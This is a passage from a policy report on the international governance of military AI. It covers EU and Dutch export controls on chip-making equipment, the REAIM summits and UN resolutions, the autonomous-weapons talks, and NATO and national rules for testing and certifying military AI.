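The national controls were similar but not identical, so a company with factories in several EU countries could face different rules in each. In September 2025, the European Commission therefore updated the EU's dual-use list to include items that EU governments supported but Wassenaar members had not unanimously accepted, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. The updated list took effect on 15 November and applies directly in all 27 EU countries, including those, such as Cyprus, that had no national controls on these items.

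This was the first time since 2022 that the Commission acted without international consensus, according to a Financial Times report cited in Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade*. The new entries are numbered in their own "500 series", with quantum computers under 4A506. Britain adopted similar entries on 16 December 2025, according to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*. Countries outside the group may follow without negotiating, since some already copy the EU's list, as the Australia Group found with chemicals.

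Wassenaar's members still agreed on some changes to its lists in 2025, and the Commission included these in its next update, in September 2026. That update also covers more chip-making equipment and some advanced computing chips, partly because of extra commitments by EU countries (The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026)). Britain planned similar changes for 1 December 2026. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) likewise separates what Wassenaar and the other groups agreed from Britain's "wider international commitments". In practice, these countries now maintain a second list that Russia can't block the way it can block Wassenaar's.

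The second list doesn't stop Russia and China from developing the same technology themselves, and a shared threshold doesn't guarantee that governments will make the same decisions about licences. But suppliers can slow a buyer down without the buyer's agreement if enough of them take part. A limit on how armies use AI would not have this advantage, because the armies themselves would have to comply.

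### Dutch lithography machines

The Netherlands has a stronger position than most small suppliers because only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, the most advanced kind. Lithography machines use light to project a chip's pattern onto silicon, and the short wavelength of EUV light allows very fine patterns. If the Netherlands blocks a sale, no other country can fill the order, an advantage that exporters of chemical weapons ingredients never had.

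The Star's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024) reports that the Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell EUV machines to China, a position it took under American pressure. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026) describes a letter in which the committee's chairman praised the first Trump administration for "successfully pressing the Netherlands" to halt the sales.

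In 2023, the Netherlands extended its controls to some older machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. *Updated Dutch Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment and Related Government Documents*, a translation by the Washington think tank CSIS, shows that the rule applies to machines that use a particular technology or exceed a performance threshold. Immersion machines, which put water between the lens and the silicon to sharpen the image, met the threshold if they could line up successive layers of a chip to within 1.5 nanometres. An inspector can measure this alignment, just as a laboratory can measure a qubit's error rate.

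Two of ASML's mid-range immersion models, the 1970i and the 1980i, fell outside the Dutch threshold. The United States restricted their sale to China anyway, which it could do because ASML uses American suppliers. In September 2024, the Netherlands brought both models under its own licensing. The trade minister, Reinette Klever, said, "I'm making this decision for our safety." Techzine's *Dutch government ‘harmonizes’ ASML restrictions with US* described the change as "Same rules, a different regulator", and ASML expected no effect on its earnings.

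The Dutch government regained the right to decide on individual licences, and its security concerns may well be sincere. It had also resisted some American demands, mainly by letting ASML keep servicing machines in China. But the main restrictions closely followed American policy. The Netherlands can stop a sale by itself because ASML has a monopoly, but ASML's dependence on American parts makes it hard to allow a sale that Washington opposes. Another small state with a scarce technology would have more freedom if it also controlled the important components.

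The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, has tested how far the Netherlands can resist American pressure. Lawmakers from both parties introduced it in April 2026 to make allies adopt stricter American controls on chip-making equipment, including immersion DUV machines. It would also press the Netherlands to restrict servicing. Allies would have 150 days to comply, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). ASML has much to lose, since it earned 33% of its revenue in China in 2025 (Techzine's *New U.S. law aims to halt ASML sales to China*).

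The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington in June to lobby against the bill, and said it was "exceptional" to take such concerns to Congress (The Star's *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs* (2026)). The Netherlands also joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on supply chains for chips and AI, but it was unclear how much influence the Dutch had over the bill (Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance*). In November, the Dutch government formally rejected the bill, citing sovereignty and economic risks, and called its reach unacceptable between partners. Congress may not act on the bill until 2027 (IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026)).

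## Military AI diplomacy: the Netherlands, South Korea and the REAIM summits

Since 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea have led an effort to agree on how armed forces should use AI, through three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) and a yearly resolution at the UN General Assembly. The summit documents have become more specific, especially about testing, although none of the three contains a test that a system could fail. Fewer states endorsed the latest document.

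### The Hague, 2023

The Netherlands held the first REAIM summit in February 2023. It wanted to widen the debate beyond autonomous weapons and to bring companies and researchers together with governments, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*. The summits have been open to every state except Russia, which the organisers left out because of its invasion of Ukraine.

The first REAIM summit produced the Call to Action, a general statement about the risks and opportunities of military AI. Fifty-eight states endorsed it, according to GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of a commission that the Dutch foreign ministry launched at the summit. China and the United States were both among them, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a research school in Singapore, and Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026), although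 a Reuters report in Dawn does not include China among the endorsers. No later summit has produced a document that both countries endorsed.

It helped that the Call to Action was undemanding. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, describe the summits' typical commitments as "common-sense", such as using AI in ways that comply with the law of armed conflict, which states already had to do.

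At the same summit, the United States launched its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Under the declaration, each military AI system should have a well-defined use, and armed forces should test it rigorously for that use throughout its life. It sets no figures either. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, and the process also helped participants build expertise. By mid-2026 the United States had suspended its work on the declaration, even though, according to Just Security, the text had gained "considerable traction among like-minded states".

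NORSAR ran a similar risk by relying on American money. REAIM has had less money and influence behind it, but several countries take turns hosting it, so it doesn't depend on any one country in the same way.

### Seoul, 2024

South Korea hosted the second summit in September 2024, with Singapore as a partner. Sixty-three states, including the United States but not China, endorsed the summit's document, the Blueprint for Action.

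The full text, REAIM (2024), has 20 paragraphs. One lists the uses of AI that deserve particular attention:

- weapons;
- systems that support decisions in combat;
- cyber operations;
- electronic warfare;
- information operations.

According to another paragraph, the people who work with these systems should be able to "adequately understand, explain, trace and trust" what the software produces. The most demanding sentence calls for human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". That covers the analysis a president relies on as well as the order to launch.

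The Blueprint is much weaker on testing. Its endorsers only "commit to engaging in further discussions" on measures such as rigorous testing protocols, accreditation and continuous monitoring, so a defence ministry could endorse it without changing how it tests anything. Another paragraph adds that work on responsible AI should not hamper research and development.

### A Coruña, 2026

Spain held the third REAIM summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, after a delay of several months. Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands ran the preparations with France, Kenya and other partners, according to UNIDIR's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026). The preparations included a tabletop exercise on how armed forces should buy AI systems and check that they work.

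Eighty-five states attended, but published counts of how many endorsed the outcome, Pathways to Action, range from 35 to 45. States could join after the summit, so the count depends on the date:

- 35 had endorsed it when the summit closed, according to Reuters.
- 40 had done so by 26 February, according to RSIS.
- 45 appear by name on the later list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

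Just Security still reported a total of 39 in March, probably from an older list. The latest total is the best one to compare with those from the earlier summits, which may also include late additions.

| Summit | Document | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 58 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 63 | Yes | No |
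| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

Support therefore fell by 29% after Seoul, rather than the 44% that the closing-day figure suggests. That is still a large drop.

The 45 endorsing states include 22 of the EU's 27 members, along with Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Ukraine. Four are African: Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal. Russia, Israel, India and Brazil did not endorse the document. Neither did Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, four of the five countries that recently left the Mine Ban Treaty. Finland, the fifth, did. Just Security found no official statement from any state about why it did or didn't endorse the text. Opposition to military limits among states near Russia can't fully explain the pattern, since Finland and Ukraine both endorsed the text.

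### Why the United States and China stayed out

Without official explanations, the reasons have to come from what the two governments did elsewhere and from people who were at the summit.

Some states may have declined to endorse the document because it had become too specific. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some states were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies. Just Security also connects the absences to the more detailed text. That explanation doesn't fit the American decision very well, because the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already requires rigorous testing, and the United States asked other states for much the same in its 2023 declaration.

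A change in American policy seems more likely to have been decisive. The United States voted for a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but against its successor in 2025. In explaining its opposition, it warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). REAIM's documents create no such regime, but a government with that worry has little reason to sign a third document. The United States still sent a delegation to Spain, though a much smaller one than it had sent to Seoul.

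China had also refused the vaguer text in Seoul, so the extra detail can't fully explain its refusal. But it voted for the 2025 UN resolution that the Netherlands and South Korea had sponsored, so it may object less to discussing military AI than to doing so at REAIM. China also has advanced military AI and, as Just Security points out, is likely to be cautious about limits on it.

Delegates also told Reuters that tensions between the United States and Europe had made some governments hesitant to sign joint agreements. Horowitz and Kahn likewise argue that states unsure of their relations with Washington find it hard to commit to principles it might oppose. Horowitz was a member of the Dutch-backed commission, so he isn't a neutral observer of REAIM, but the fall in endorsements is consistent with their argument. The fall also partly supports Drezner, since the coalition seems to have lost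 some of its smaller members because the great powers were absent.

### Paragraph 15 as a technical standard

Most of the 28 paragraphs in REAIM's Pathways to Action are still principles, but paragraph 15 comes close to outlining a technical standard. Under it, states should promote robust testing and write test requirements into their policies, doctrine and purchasing. Testing should include certification "where appropriate", and systems should have "defined use cases for which they have been tested and validated".

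The made-up standard for target-recognition software from earlier makes a useful comparison.

| What a tester needs | Pathways to Action | Made-up standard |
|---|---|---|
| Test material | Not specified | 10,000 aerial images that the developer has never seen |
| Pass mark | "Proportionate to intended benefits and risks" | At most 0.5% of civilian vehicles classed as military, and at least 95% of military ones found |
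| Conditions of use | The use cases covered by testing | Daylight, dry open terrain, drone below 3,000 metres |
| Records | Audit trails and incident reports (paragraph 18), with no set contents | Software version, image, score and operator's decision, for five years |

Two ministries could buy the same software and both follow paragraph 15, even if one accepts an error rate of 5% and the other allows only 0.1%. Each would only have to argue that its requirement was proportionate. The paragraph also doesn't specify who should certify, so a ministry could leave certification to the developer.

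The clause on use cases is the most useful part. If a ministry keeps a written list of the conditions in which it has tested a system, an investigator can compare that list with what happened. Suppose an army has tested its software only in dry open terrain, and a unit then uses it in a snow-covered town and hits a bus. The investigator can see that the unit went beyond the tested use without knowing the correct error rate. But this depends on how precisely the ministry describes each use, since "surveillance in Europe" would cover both the dry terrain and the snowy town.

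Other paragraphs add steps that an outsider could check, at least in part. States should assess a system's risks before deploying it, update the assessment as conditions change, and train operators before the system enters service. Paragraph 21 encourages ministries to appoint a national contact, for example a "Chief Responsible AI Officer". Anyone could find out whether a ministry has appointed one, though the appointment wouldn't show that its systems work.

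There are reasonable arguments for this vagueness. A single error limit would not suit both a target-recognition system and a program that predicts when a truck needs new brakes, and 45 governments would probably never have agreed on one. The Montreux Document on private security companies was also vague, but a committee that included customers, companies and human rights groups later wrote an auditable standard. The REAIM summits have not set up anything comparable.

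Paragraph 15 does point to purchasing, which gave the security companies' standard its force, but it leaves each government to write its own test.

### What the Global Commission asked for

Five months earlier, the Dutch foreign ministry's Global Commission had asked for considerably more. Yun Byung-se, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired the commission, and its 17 other members included the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng as well as lawyers, philosophers and defence specialists. It met in five regions. The defence ministries of Britain, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and Spain sent comments while it worked on the report, so its proposals can't have surprised the summit's organisers.

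GC REAIM made five main recommendations:

- base military AI on international law and relevant ethical principles;
- agree, in legally binding form, that humans will decide on any use of nuclear weapons;
- adopt national policies that keep humans responsible and require rigorous testing;
- set up a permanent dialogue among governments, companies and civil society;
- create a central network of experts to share knowledge and help states build up their skills.

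According to RSIS, Pathways to Action includes only the recommendations on law and national policies, which a government can carry out alone. The other three would have required governments to make binding joint commitments or fund something permanent.

HCSS's *GC REAIM at the REAIM 2026 Summit* is more positive. HCSS, a think tank in The Hague that served as the Commission's secretariat, presents the summit document's reference to the report as proof of a "direct contribution" to policy. In that document, states only "take note" of the report, a diplomatic phrase that commits them to nothing. But the document's paragraphs on testing and human responsibility are close to what the Commission wanted, so the Commission probably had some limited influence.

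The states moved backwards on nuclear weapons by leaving the Seoul document's sentence on human control out of Pathways to Action. Two months before the summit, the UN General Assembly had voted by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists Britain and France among the nine. Both later endorsed Pathways to Action. The Commission notes that several nuclear powers already have a policy of leaving launch decisions to humans, but they seem unwilling to let other states make that policy an obligation.

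For technical standards, though, REAIM's most important gap is the lack of an expert network. The seismologists in the Group of Scientific Experts had 20 years and three trials to correct their mistakes, whereas REAIM brings experts together for two days every year or two. Pathways to Action encourages regional centres of excellence, knowledge-sharing hubs and directories of contacts, which could grow into a network if somebody funded them. UNIDIR also opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in Geneva in June 2026. The centre is meant to combine research, dialogue and training, so it could host technical work, but drafting a test method would be a considerable further step.

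### The resolutions at the UN

The Netherlands and South Korea have also sponsored a resolution on military AI every year since 2024 at the UN General Assembly, where no single state can block a text.

The Assembly adopted the first one, resolution 79/239, in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. Russia and North Korea voted against it. In 2025 the UN secretary-general published the organisation's first report on military AI (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*).

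Resolution 80/58 followed in December 2025 with 167 votes in favour, 5 against and 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States opposed it, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. The sponsors lost US support but gained votes overall. The resolution was modest, and its main practical result was a three-day meeting.

*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes a meeting on military AI, held in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, as the first of its kind under UN auspices. The United States did not attend. Experts told the delegates about systems already in use, including the Maven Smart System, which had helped American forces identify targets in Iran earlier that year. Participants considered options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out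 of decisions to kill. They agreed on none of these, but most wanted to continue the discussions.

According to Just Security, most states wanted to continue the discussions in a new UN process, and many favoured an open-ended working group, which any UN member can join. Timing was a problem for the sponsors because the Assembly's disarmament committee would vote in October, before the November conference that would decide the future of the autonomous weapons talks. Many states wanted to know the result of that conference before they set up another forum, and small delegations were already struggling to cover the existing ones.

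The committee adopted the third resolution on 30 October 2026 with 171 votes in favour. Nguyen (2026) reports in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, an article on the South Korean government's website, that the resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use of AI. This seems to be more than another three-day meeting but less than the working group that many states had asked for.

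These majorities are much larger than REAIM's, partly because the resolutions commit states to less. A state that votes for one agrees to another discussion, while a state that endorses Pathways to Action accepts, at least politically, that it should test its systems and keep records. Well over 100 governments have voted for a resolution without endorsing Pathways to Action, and that gap is probably a better guide to the prospects for a common standard than the 171 votes in favour.

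### Russia's objection

Russia attended the June meeting and submitted a working paper. It said it could accept a dialogue on military AI if the dialogue was inclusive, worked by consensus and involved all the big powers. According to Just Security's summary of the statement, Russia also called the REAIM summits "destructive" and accused a narrow group of countries of trying to impose ready-made solutions on everyone else.

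Many developing countries have made a similar complaint about the Australia Group and its export control list. The complaint is partly justified here too, because nearly half of the states that endorsed Pathways to Action belong to the EU, and the organisers never invited Russia.

The sponsors answer such criticism in general terms in Pathways to Action, which describes REAIM as a place to develop ideas that "complement and reinforce parallel initiatives", with companies and researchers taking part as well as governments. Just Security expects the sponsors to defend holding the summits alongside the UN process in the same way, on the grounds that the summits bring in outsiders and the UN includes every state.

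That answer is fair but limited. The Netherlands and South Korea did take the subject to the General Assembly, where Russia has a vote, and no state has to follow a REAIM document. The documents also have less content than the charge of "ready-made solutions" implies, since paragraph 15 leaves almost every technical question open. The objection would be stronger if the coalition agreed on a real test and its members then required foreign suppliers to pass it.

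Russia proposed moving the discussion to the UN Disarmament Commission, which includes all UN members and works by consensus. Earlier that year, the United States had opposed putting emerging technologies on the commission's agenda, and the dispute had kept the commission from meeting formally. An article in Just Security suggests that Russia's proposal was mischievous.

A consensus rule might bring both Russia and the United States into a new UN process, because each could block any result it disliked. The sponsors would have to decide whether the two countries' participation was worth the risk of a veto. The talks on autonomous weapons already operate by consensus and give some idea of what to expect.

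### The autonomous weapons talks

On 5 September 2026 the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced that 128 countries in the Dutch-chaired CCW expert group had agreed on a text defining autonomous weapons, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The agreement was a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Løvold, who wants a treaty, calls the group's report "heavily watered-down" and blames Russia and the United States.

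The treaty's members met that November to decide what to do with it. Russia objected to the presence of observers, including the EU and civil society groups, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026). As described earlier, seven states pushed for a binding agreement and the United States favored voluntary norms. Russia considered any restrictions or bans premature, while the EU wanted an "ambitious negotiating mandate" and left the legal form open.

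Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, every operative part of the plan was in square brackets, marking disputed wording. According to Løvold, the majority then retreated in stages. It first replaced the "protocol" with an instrument of binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, then dropped the presumption. The Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

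The final text commits states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives 2028 as the target date. Because the instrument requires consensus, either Russia or the United States can still block it. States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as Canada and Norway did for landmines and cluster munitions.

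Even a binding treaty would not settle how to test military AI. It would cover only autonomous weapons, and most of the argument in Geneva was about whether to negotiate, not what a system should be able to do.

### Nairobi, 2027

In February 2026, RSIS saw no sign of a fourth REAIM summit. Kenya then announced at the June meeting in Geneva that it would host one in Nairobi in April 2027.

Outside experts have proposed different priorities for the summit. RSIS thinks three outcome documents are enough and would rather see them implemented. Horowitz and Kahn want the middle powers to take over the training and advice once provided through the American declaration, without worrying much about whether Washington and Beijing take part. Just Security suggests giving developing countries better access to the companies that build the technology. These proposals are compatible, and all three would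 serve Kenya better than another set of principles.

Pathways to Action also asks future hosts to work with industry on practical guidance. The common format for recording tests described earlier would be a good start because it doesn't require American or Russian consent. But the ministries with the most results would have to share them, and so far they have agreed to exchange information only "where consistent with national security".

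## NATO and defence ministries: from AI principles to testing and certification

NATO has advantages over the REAIM summits. Its 32 members plan to fight together, many buy the same equipment, and they already have a procedure for agreeing on technical details. NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021 and later promised a certification standard by the end of 2023, but its main public accounts of the AI work still don't mention a finished one. The more detailed testing rules have come from national defence ministries.

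### How a STANAG is made

In a STANAG, NATO members agree to apply a particular standard so that their forces can work together. The process has five main steps:

1. A member country or NATO body proposes a standard, and the committee responsible for that field decides whether the alliance needs it.
2. A custodian, usually a specialist from one country or NATO centre, leads the drafting, and experts from other members comment.
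3. Each country decides whether to ratify the result. It can attach reservations, which identify the parts it will not apply or will apply only with limits.
4. Once enough countries have ratified, the NATO Standardization Office issues the agreement.
5. Each country that ratified it changes its own orders, manuals or purchase contracts and tells NATO when it has done so.

An ally can object while the committee is deciding on the work, but it can also decline to ratify without stopping the others. Allies can also ratify with reservations, so the number of ratifications can overstate how uniformly armies apply a standard. Suppose ten countries ratify a STANAG that requires a new test after every update to an AI system, but four reserve the right to skip it for minor updates. Only six have promised to retest after every update, though their partners know which countries those are.

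Small members have their best opportunity in the second step, because the custodian shapes the first draft. Slovenia, with about two million people, hosts NATO's mountain warfare centre, which led the drafting of the alliance's guidance on land operations in mountains. A catalogue of current NATO standards published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence dates the agreement on this guidance to April 2024. The guidance is tactical doctrine rather than a measurable standard, and the large allies had little to lose from it. But Slovenia could lead the work without a large army or market because it had people with the knowledge and time to write the guidance.

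Most STANAGs are covering agreements. The technical content is in a separate publication and further material is in supporting documents, so NATO can update some parts much more often than others. The agreement on how members operate helicopters from one another's ships dates from 2017, but its supporting table of compatible aircraft and ships reached version 36 in February 2026. By contrast, the standard test of how warships withstand underwater explosions has been in force since 1976.

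An AI standard would need something like the helicopter table. Officials could use it to list which versions of a program had passed the test, and under what conditions, without asking every country to ratify the agreement again.

### The certification standard promised for 2023

NATO's *Innovation and technology* web page, updated on 30 November 2026, lists the six AI principles of 2021 as lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes people's ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The reliability principle comes closest to a test. Like the American declaration of 2023, it calls for testing a system for a well-defined use throughout its life but sets no error rate.

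In 2022 the allies agreed to set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to turn these principles into practical tools. Each member nominates one person, so Luxembourg has as many seats as the United States. In the board's founding text, NATO named the certification standard as one of the board's key products. NATO's own bodies would have to comply with the standard, but member countries could choose whether to use it.

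The board began work on the standard on 7 February 2023. NATO (2023) said the standard would turn the principles into "concrete checks and balances" and help companies and institutions to check new AI projects. Lawyers, engineers, military personnel and ethics specialists sat on the board. Finland and Sweden took part before they joined the alliance.

There is little public sign that the board finished its standard. *NATO News*, the NATO Library's list of announcements about AI, includes the start of work in February 2023 and the revised AI strategy of July 2024, but no announcement of a completed standard between them. NATO's November 2026 page describes the strategy and the board but does not mention a completed standard. In the Ukrainian ministry's August 2026 catalogue, none of the naval, land or air agreements (numbered in the 1000s, 2000s and 3000s) has artificial intelligence in its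 title.

This doesn't prove that the board failed. NATO has other series of agreements, and the founding text never specified that the certification standard would be a STANAG. The board may have produced a document for internal use. But companies can't build to a standard they haven't seen, and outside experts can't check it for faults, as they did with the NSA's ciphers.

The technology changed during the work, which may be one reason for the delay. NATO (2024) revised its AI strategy partly to take account of generative AI, which produces text or images rather than only classifying them. Checks written for image recognition might not suit a chatbot that summarises intelligence reports.

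Even a finished certificate might not have shown how well a system works. The founding text calls for a "process standard", which would set out how a project team should work, much as the private security standard does for companies. Project leaders would also periodically assess their own compliance with the principles, a weaker check than the OPCW's practice of sending laboratories samples whose contents they don't know. The board also had to avoid "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly, which gave it a reason to keep the requirements light.

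### Data quality and faster purchasing

NATO has made more visible progress on data. NATO (2025) introduced a framework with measurable indicators for seven qualities: accuracy, completeness, consistency, uniqueness, timeliness, validity and granularity (level of detail). It also supports records of where data came from.

Suppose an army has 10,000 labelled images of vehicles. If 300 are copies of other images and 200 have the wrong label, 97% of the images are unique and 98% have accurate labels. An ally could use those figures to decide whether to train its own software on the images. But the figures don't show whether the software will work, because images taken entirely in summer could score well on both measures and still produce software that fails in snow.

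In 2025 NATO leaders endorsed a plan for members to buy new technology faster and bring new products into service within 24 months. The plan includes help with testing and the creation of "NATO standards of approval that build trust", though this covers technology in general, not only AI.

In 2026 the allies also announced that they would invest more than $40 billion over five years in defences against drones, and create a marketplace for products that NATO has tested and found compatible. If companies had to pass a test to sell there, they would have a strong commercial reason to do so, as security companies did once their largest customers required certificates. Small members can help by providing test sites, much as Norway provided a good site for recording Soviet nuclear tests. Latvia hosts a NATO Innovation Range, where companies demonstrated drones in 2026.

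### What existing NATO standards already cover

A ministry buying AI software can already use several NATO documents, though it would have to add its own requirements for the AI. The table gives the date of each standard's current version in the Ukrainian ministry's catalogue.

| What the buyer needs | NATO standard | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance that the supplier develops software properly | AQAP-2210, on software quality | August 2022 |
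| A record of exactly which version it has bought | ACMP-2100, on configuration management in contracts | March 2017 |
| Common labels, such as friend, hostile and unknown | APP-36, on identity descriptions | January 2023 |
| A common way to combine identification data | AIDPP-01, on combining such data | April 2023 |
| A procedure for investigating accidents with drones or missiles | AFSP-1.3, on safety investigations | May 2021 |

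The software quality standard belongs to STANAG 4107, under which members accept one another's government inspections. If Denmark buys equipment from a Dutch company, it can ask Dutch government inspectors to check the supplier's work instead of sending its own. NATO updated the list of national authorities that handle such requests in April 2026. A separate 1991 agreement covers mutual acceptance of government tests on military vehicles.

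These agreements offer small ministries a practical way to deal with their shortage of specialists. One country could specialise in testing AI for drone images and another in testing language models, and they could accept each other's results instead of each building a complete test centre. But they would still need a shared test of how often a supplier's software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, because an inspector who checks that the supplier followed its quality plan doesn't measure this.

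NATO doesn't have to write such a test from scratch. Its STANAG on aircraft grease nipples adopts an ISO standard, and its STANAG on exposure to electromagnetic fields in military workplaces adopts an IEEE standard. The alliance has had guidance on using civil standards since 2018. If a civil body produced a good method for testing image recognition, NATO could adopt it and add military conditions such as smoke, camouflage and jamming.

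### National rules on testing

The best-known national document is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and replaced it with a new version in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers only weapons, so it wouldn't apply to a program that predicts when a truck will need repair.

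Under the directive, testers must check a weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts to it. If the developer or machine learning changes the weapon after its initial operational tests, testers must check that its safety features still work. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before armed forces receive them. Some defensive systems are exempt from this review, such as human-supervised systems that protect ships from incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it if there is an urgent military need.

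Britain has broader rules in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. They cover AI throughout the ministry, from office software to weapons, and apply to each system from planning to disposal. They also make named senior officers responsible for how their organisations use AI.

Australia's best-known document, *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2021), is less binding. This technical report from the defence department's research group offers project teams a checklist and a table for recording ethical risks. For riskier projects, it proposes that contractors write a plan showing how they will meet legal and ethical requirements.

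The documents treat testing before a system enters service quite differently.

| Document | Systems covered | Testing before service | Numerical pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO principles (2021) | All military AI | Testing for a defined use | None |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Realistic tests, with approval by senior officials for some weapons | None |
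| British JSP 936 (2024) | All AI in the defence ministry | Evidence that the system is dependable, in proportion to its risks | None |
| Australian method (2021) | AI projects in defence | Risk checklist, with a detailed plan for riskier projects | None |

A small ministry could usefully combine the British document's wide scope with the American rule on retesting after changes. That rule is easy to check, because an inspector can compare the version in service with the version testers examined. The ministry would still need to set its own error limits for each use, because none of the four documents includes any.

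NATO's reliability principle closely resembles one that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020, and the United States took part in approving both. American influence is therefore likely, but the similar wording doesn't show who drafted the NATO version or which other sources they used.

Technical agreements can leave a clearer record of where their requirements came from. NATO's STANAG on aircraft electrical power, for example, lists a US military standard, a European standard and an ISO standard. If the review board publishes its certification standard, it could list its sources in the same way, which would help outsiders judge how much smaller members contributed.

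### Why Ukraine adopts NATO standards

Ukraine isn't a NATO member, but it made membership a constitutional goal in 2019 and has been replacing Soviet-era military rules with NATO ones. Because applying the alliance's standards is part of preparing to join, Ukraine had a reason to adopt some of them before they brought any military benefit.

Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 added a more urgent reason. Ukraine's partners sent it artillery that fires 155-millimetre shells, whereas most of its older guns used Soviet calibres. Its crews then had to use guns and ammunition from many countries, and needed to know whether one country's shell would fit another's gun and where it would land. NATO has a procedure for judging how far such ammunition is interchangeable, and a standard format for the tables gunners use to aim.

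This is a coordination problem, since a crew that uses the right table hits its target more often. That benefit doesn't depend on when or whether Ukraine joins NATO. Shared equipment may therefore be a more dependable reason to adopt a standard than the prospect of membership, which other governments can delay.

The same could happen with AI. If allies gave Ukraine target-recognition software that recorded its errors in a common format, Ukrainian units would probably adopt the format along with the software. They would have much less reason to accept a rule that kept a useful drone out of service for months while it was tested.

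Ukraine has no vote on NATO standardisation agreements (STANAGs), so it mostly adopts rules that others have written. But it has far more experience of recent drone warfare than most allies, and they want to learn from it. In November 2025 NATO and Ukraine launched a joint programme of up to €50 million to develop technology for urgent battlefield needs. Ukrainian engineers could use such cooperation to influence how allies test drones.

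### American systems and secret test data

NATO's dependence on the United States limits what its smaller members can do alone. Some of the alliance's standards describe American systems, including GPS satellites, so European members can't change the underlying technology. AI may deepen this dependence, since NATO's operational command has bought a version of the American Maven system. A Dutch or Norwegian custodian could write a good test, but it would be of limited use if the American supplier refused to let allies run it.

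Washington might be more willing to accept a NATO test than a UN rule, because a STANAG lets each country attach reservations and apply the standard itself. American forces would also benefit if allied software worked reliably alongside theirs. But a test that threatened sales by American companies, or delayed a system that American commanders wanted, would be much harder to agree on.

Secrecy is a problem even between close allies. A realistic test of target recognition needs images from military sensors, which may reveal the sensors' range and which vehicles are hard to identify with them. A country might therefore share only the final score. Its partners would then have to trust that the images were difficult enough and that the developer hadn't seen them beforehand. The country that owns the images could instead run the test on its allies' software, but the allies would have to trust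 that country with their software.

Countries outside NATO face a further barrier because they can't read some of its standards. The Ukrainian catalogue lists a secret volume of naval tactics by title only. The alliance's standard for identifying friendly aircraft and ships by radio also has a classified part. A non-member can't build fully compatible equipment from the public parts alone, and it can't criticise the classified requirements.

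NATO has partly solved this problem for its naval manuals. It issues some of them in two editions, an "allied" one for members and a "multinational" one that it can share with partners. It updated both editions of its submarine exercise manual, for example, on the same day in February 2024. NATO could do something similar with an AI standard, putting the test method and record format in the multinational edition and keeping the test images secret. A country such as South Korea could then test its own software in the same way as NATO members, although it would need its own images and couldn't directly compare its scores with theirs.

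## Companies and civil standards bodies in military AI

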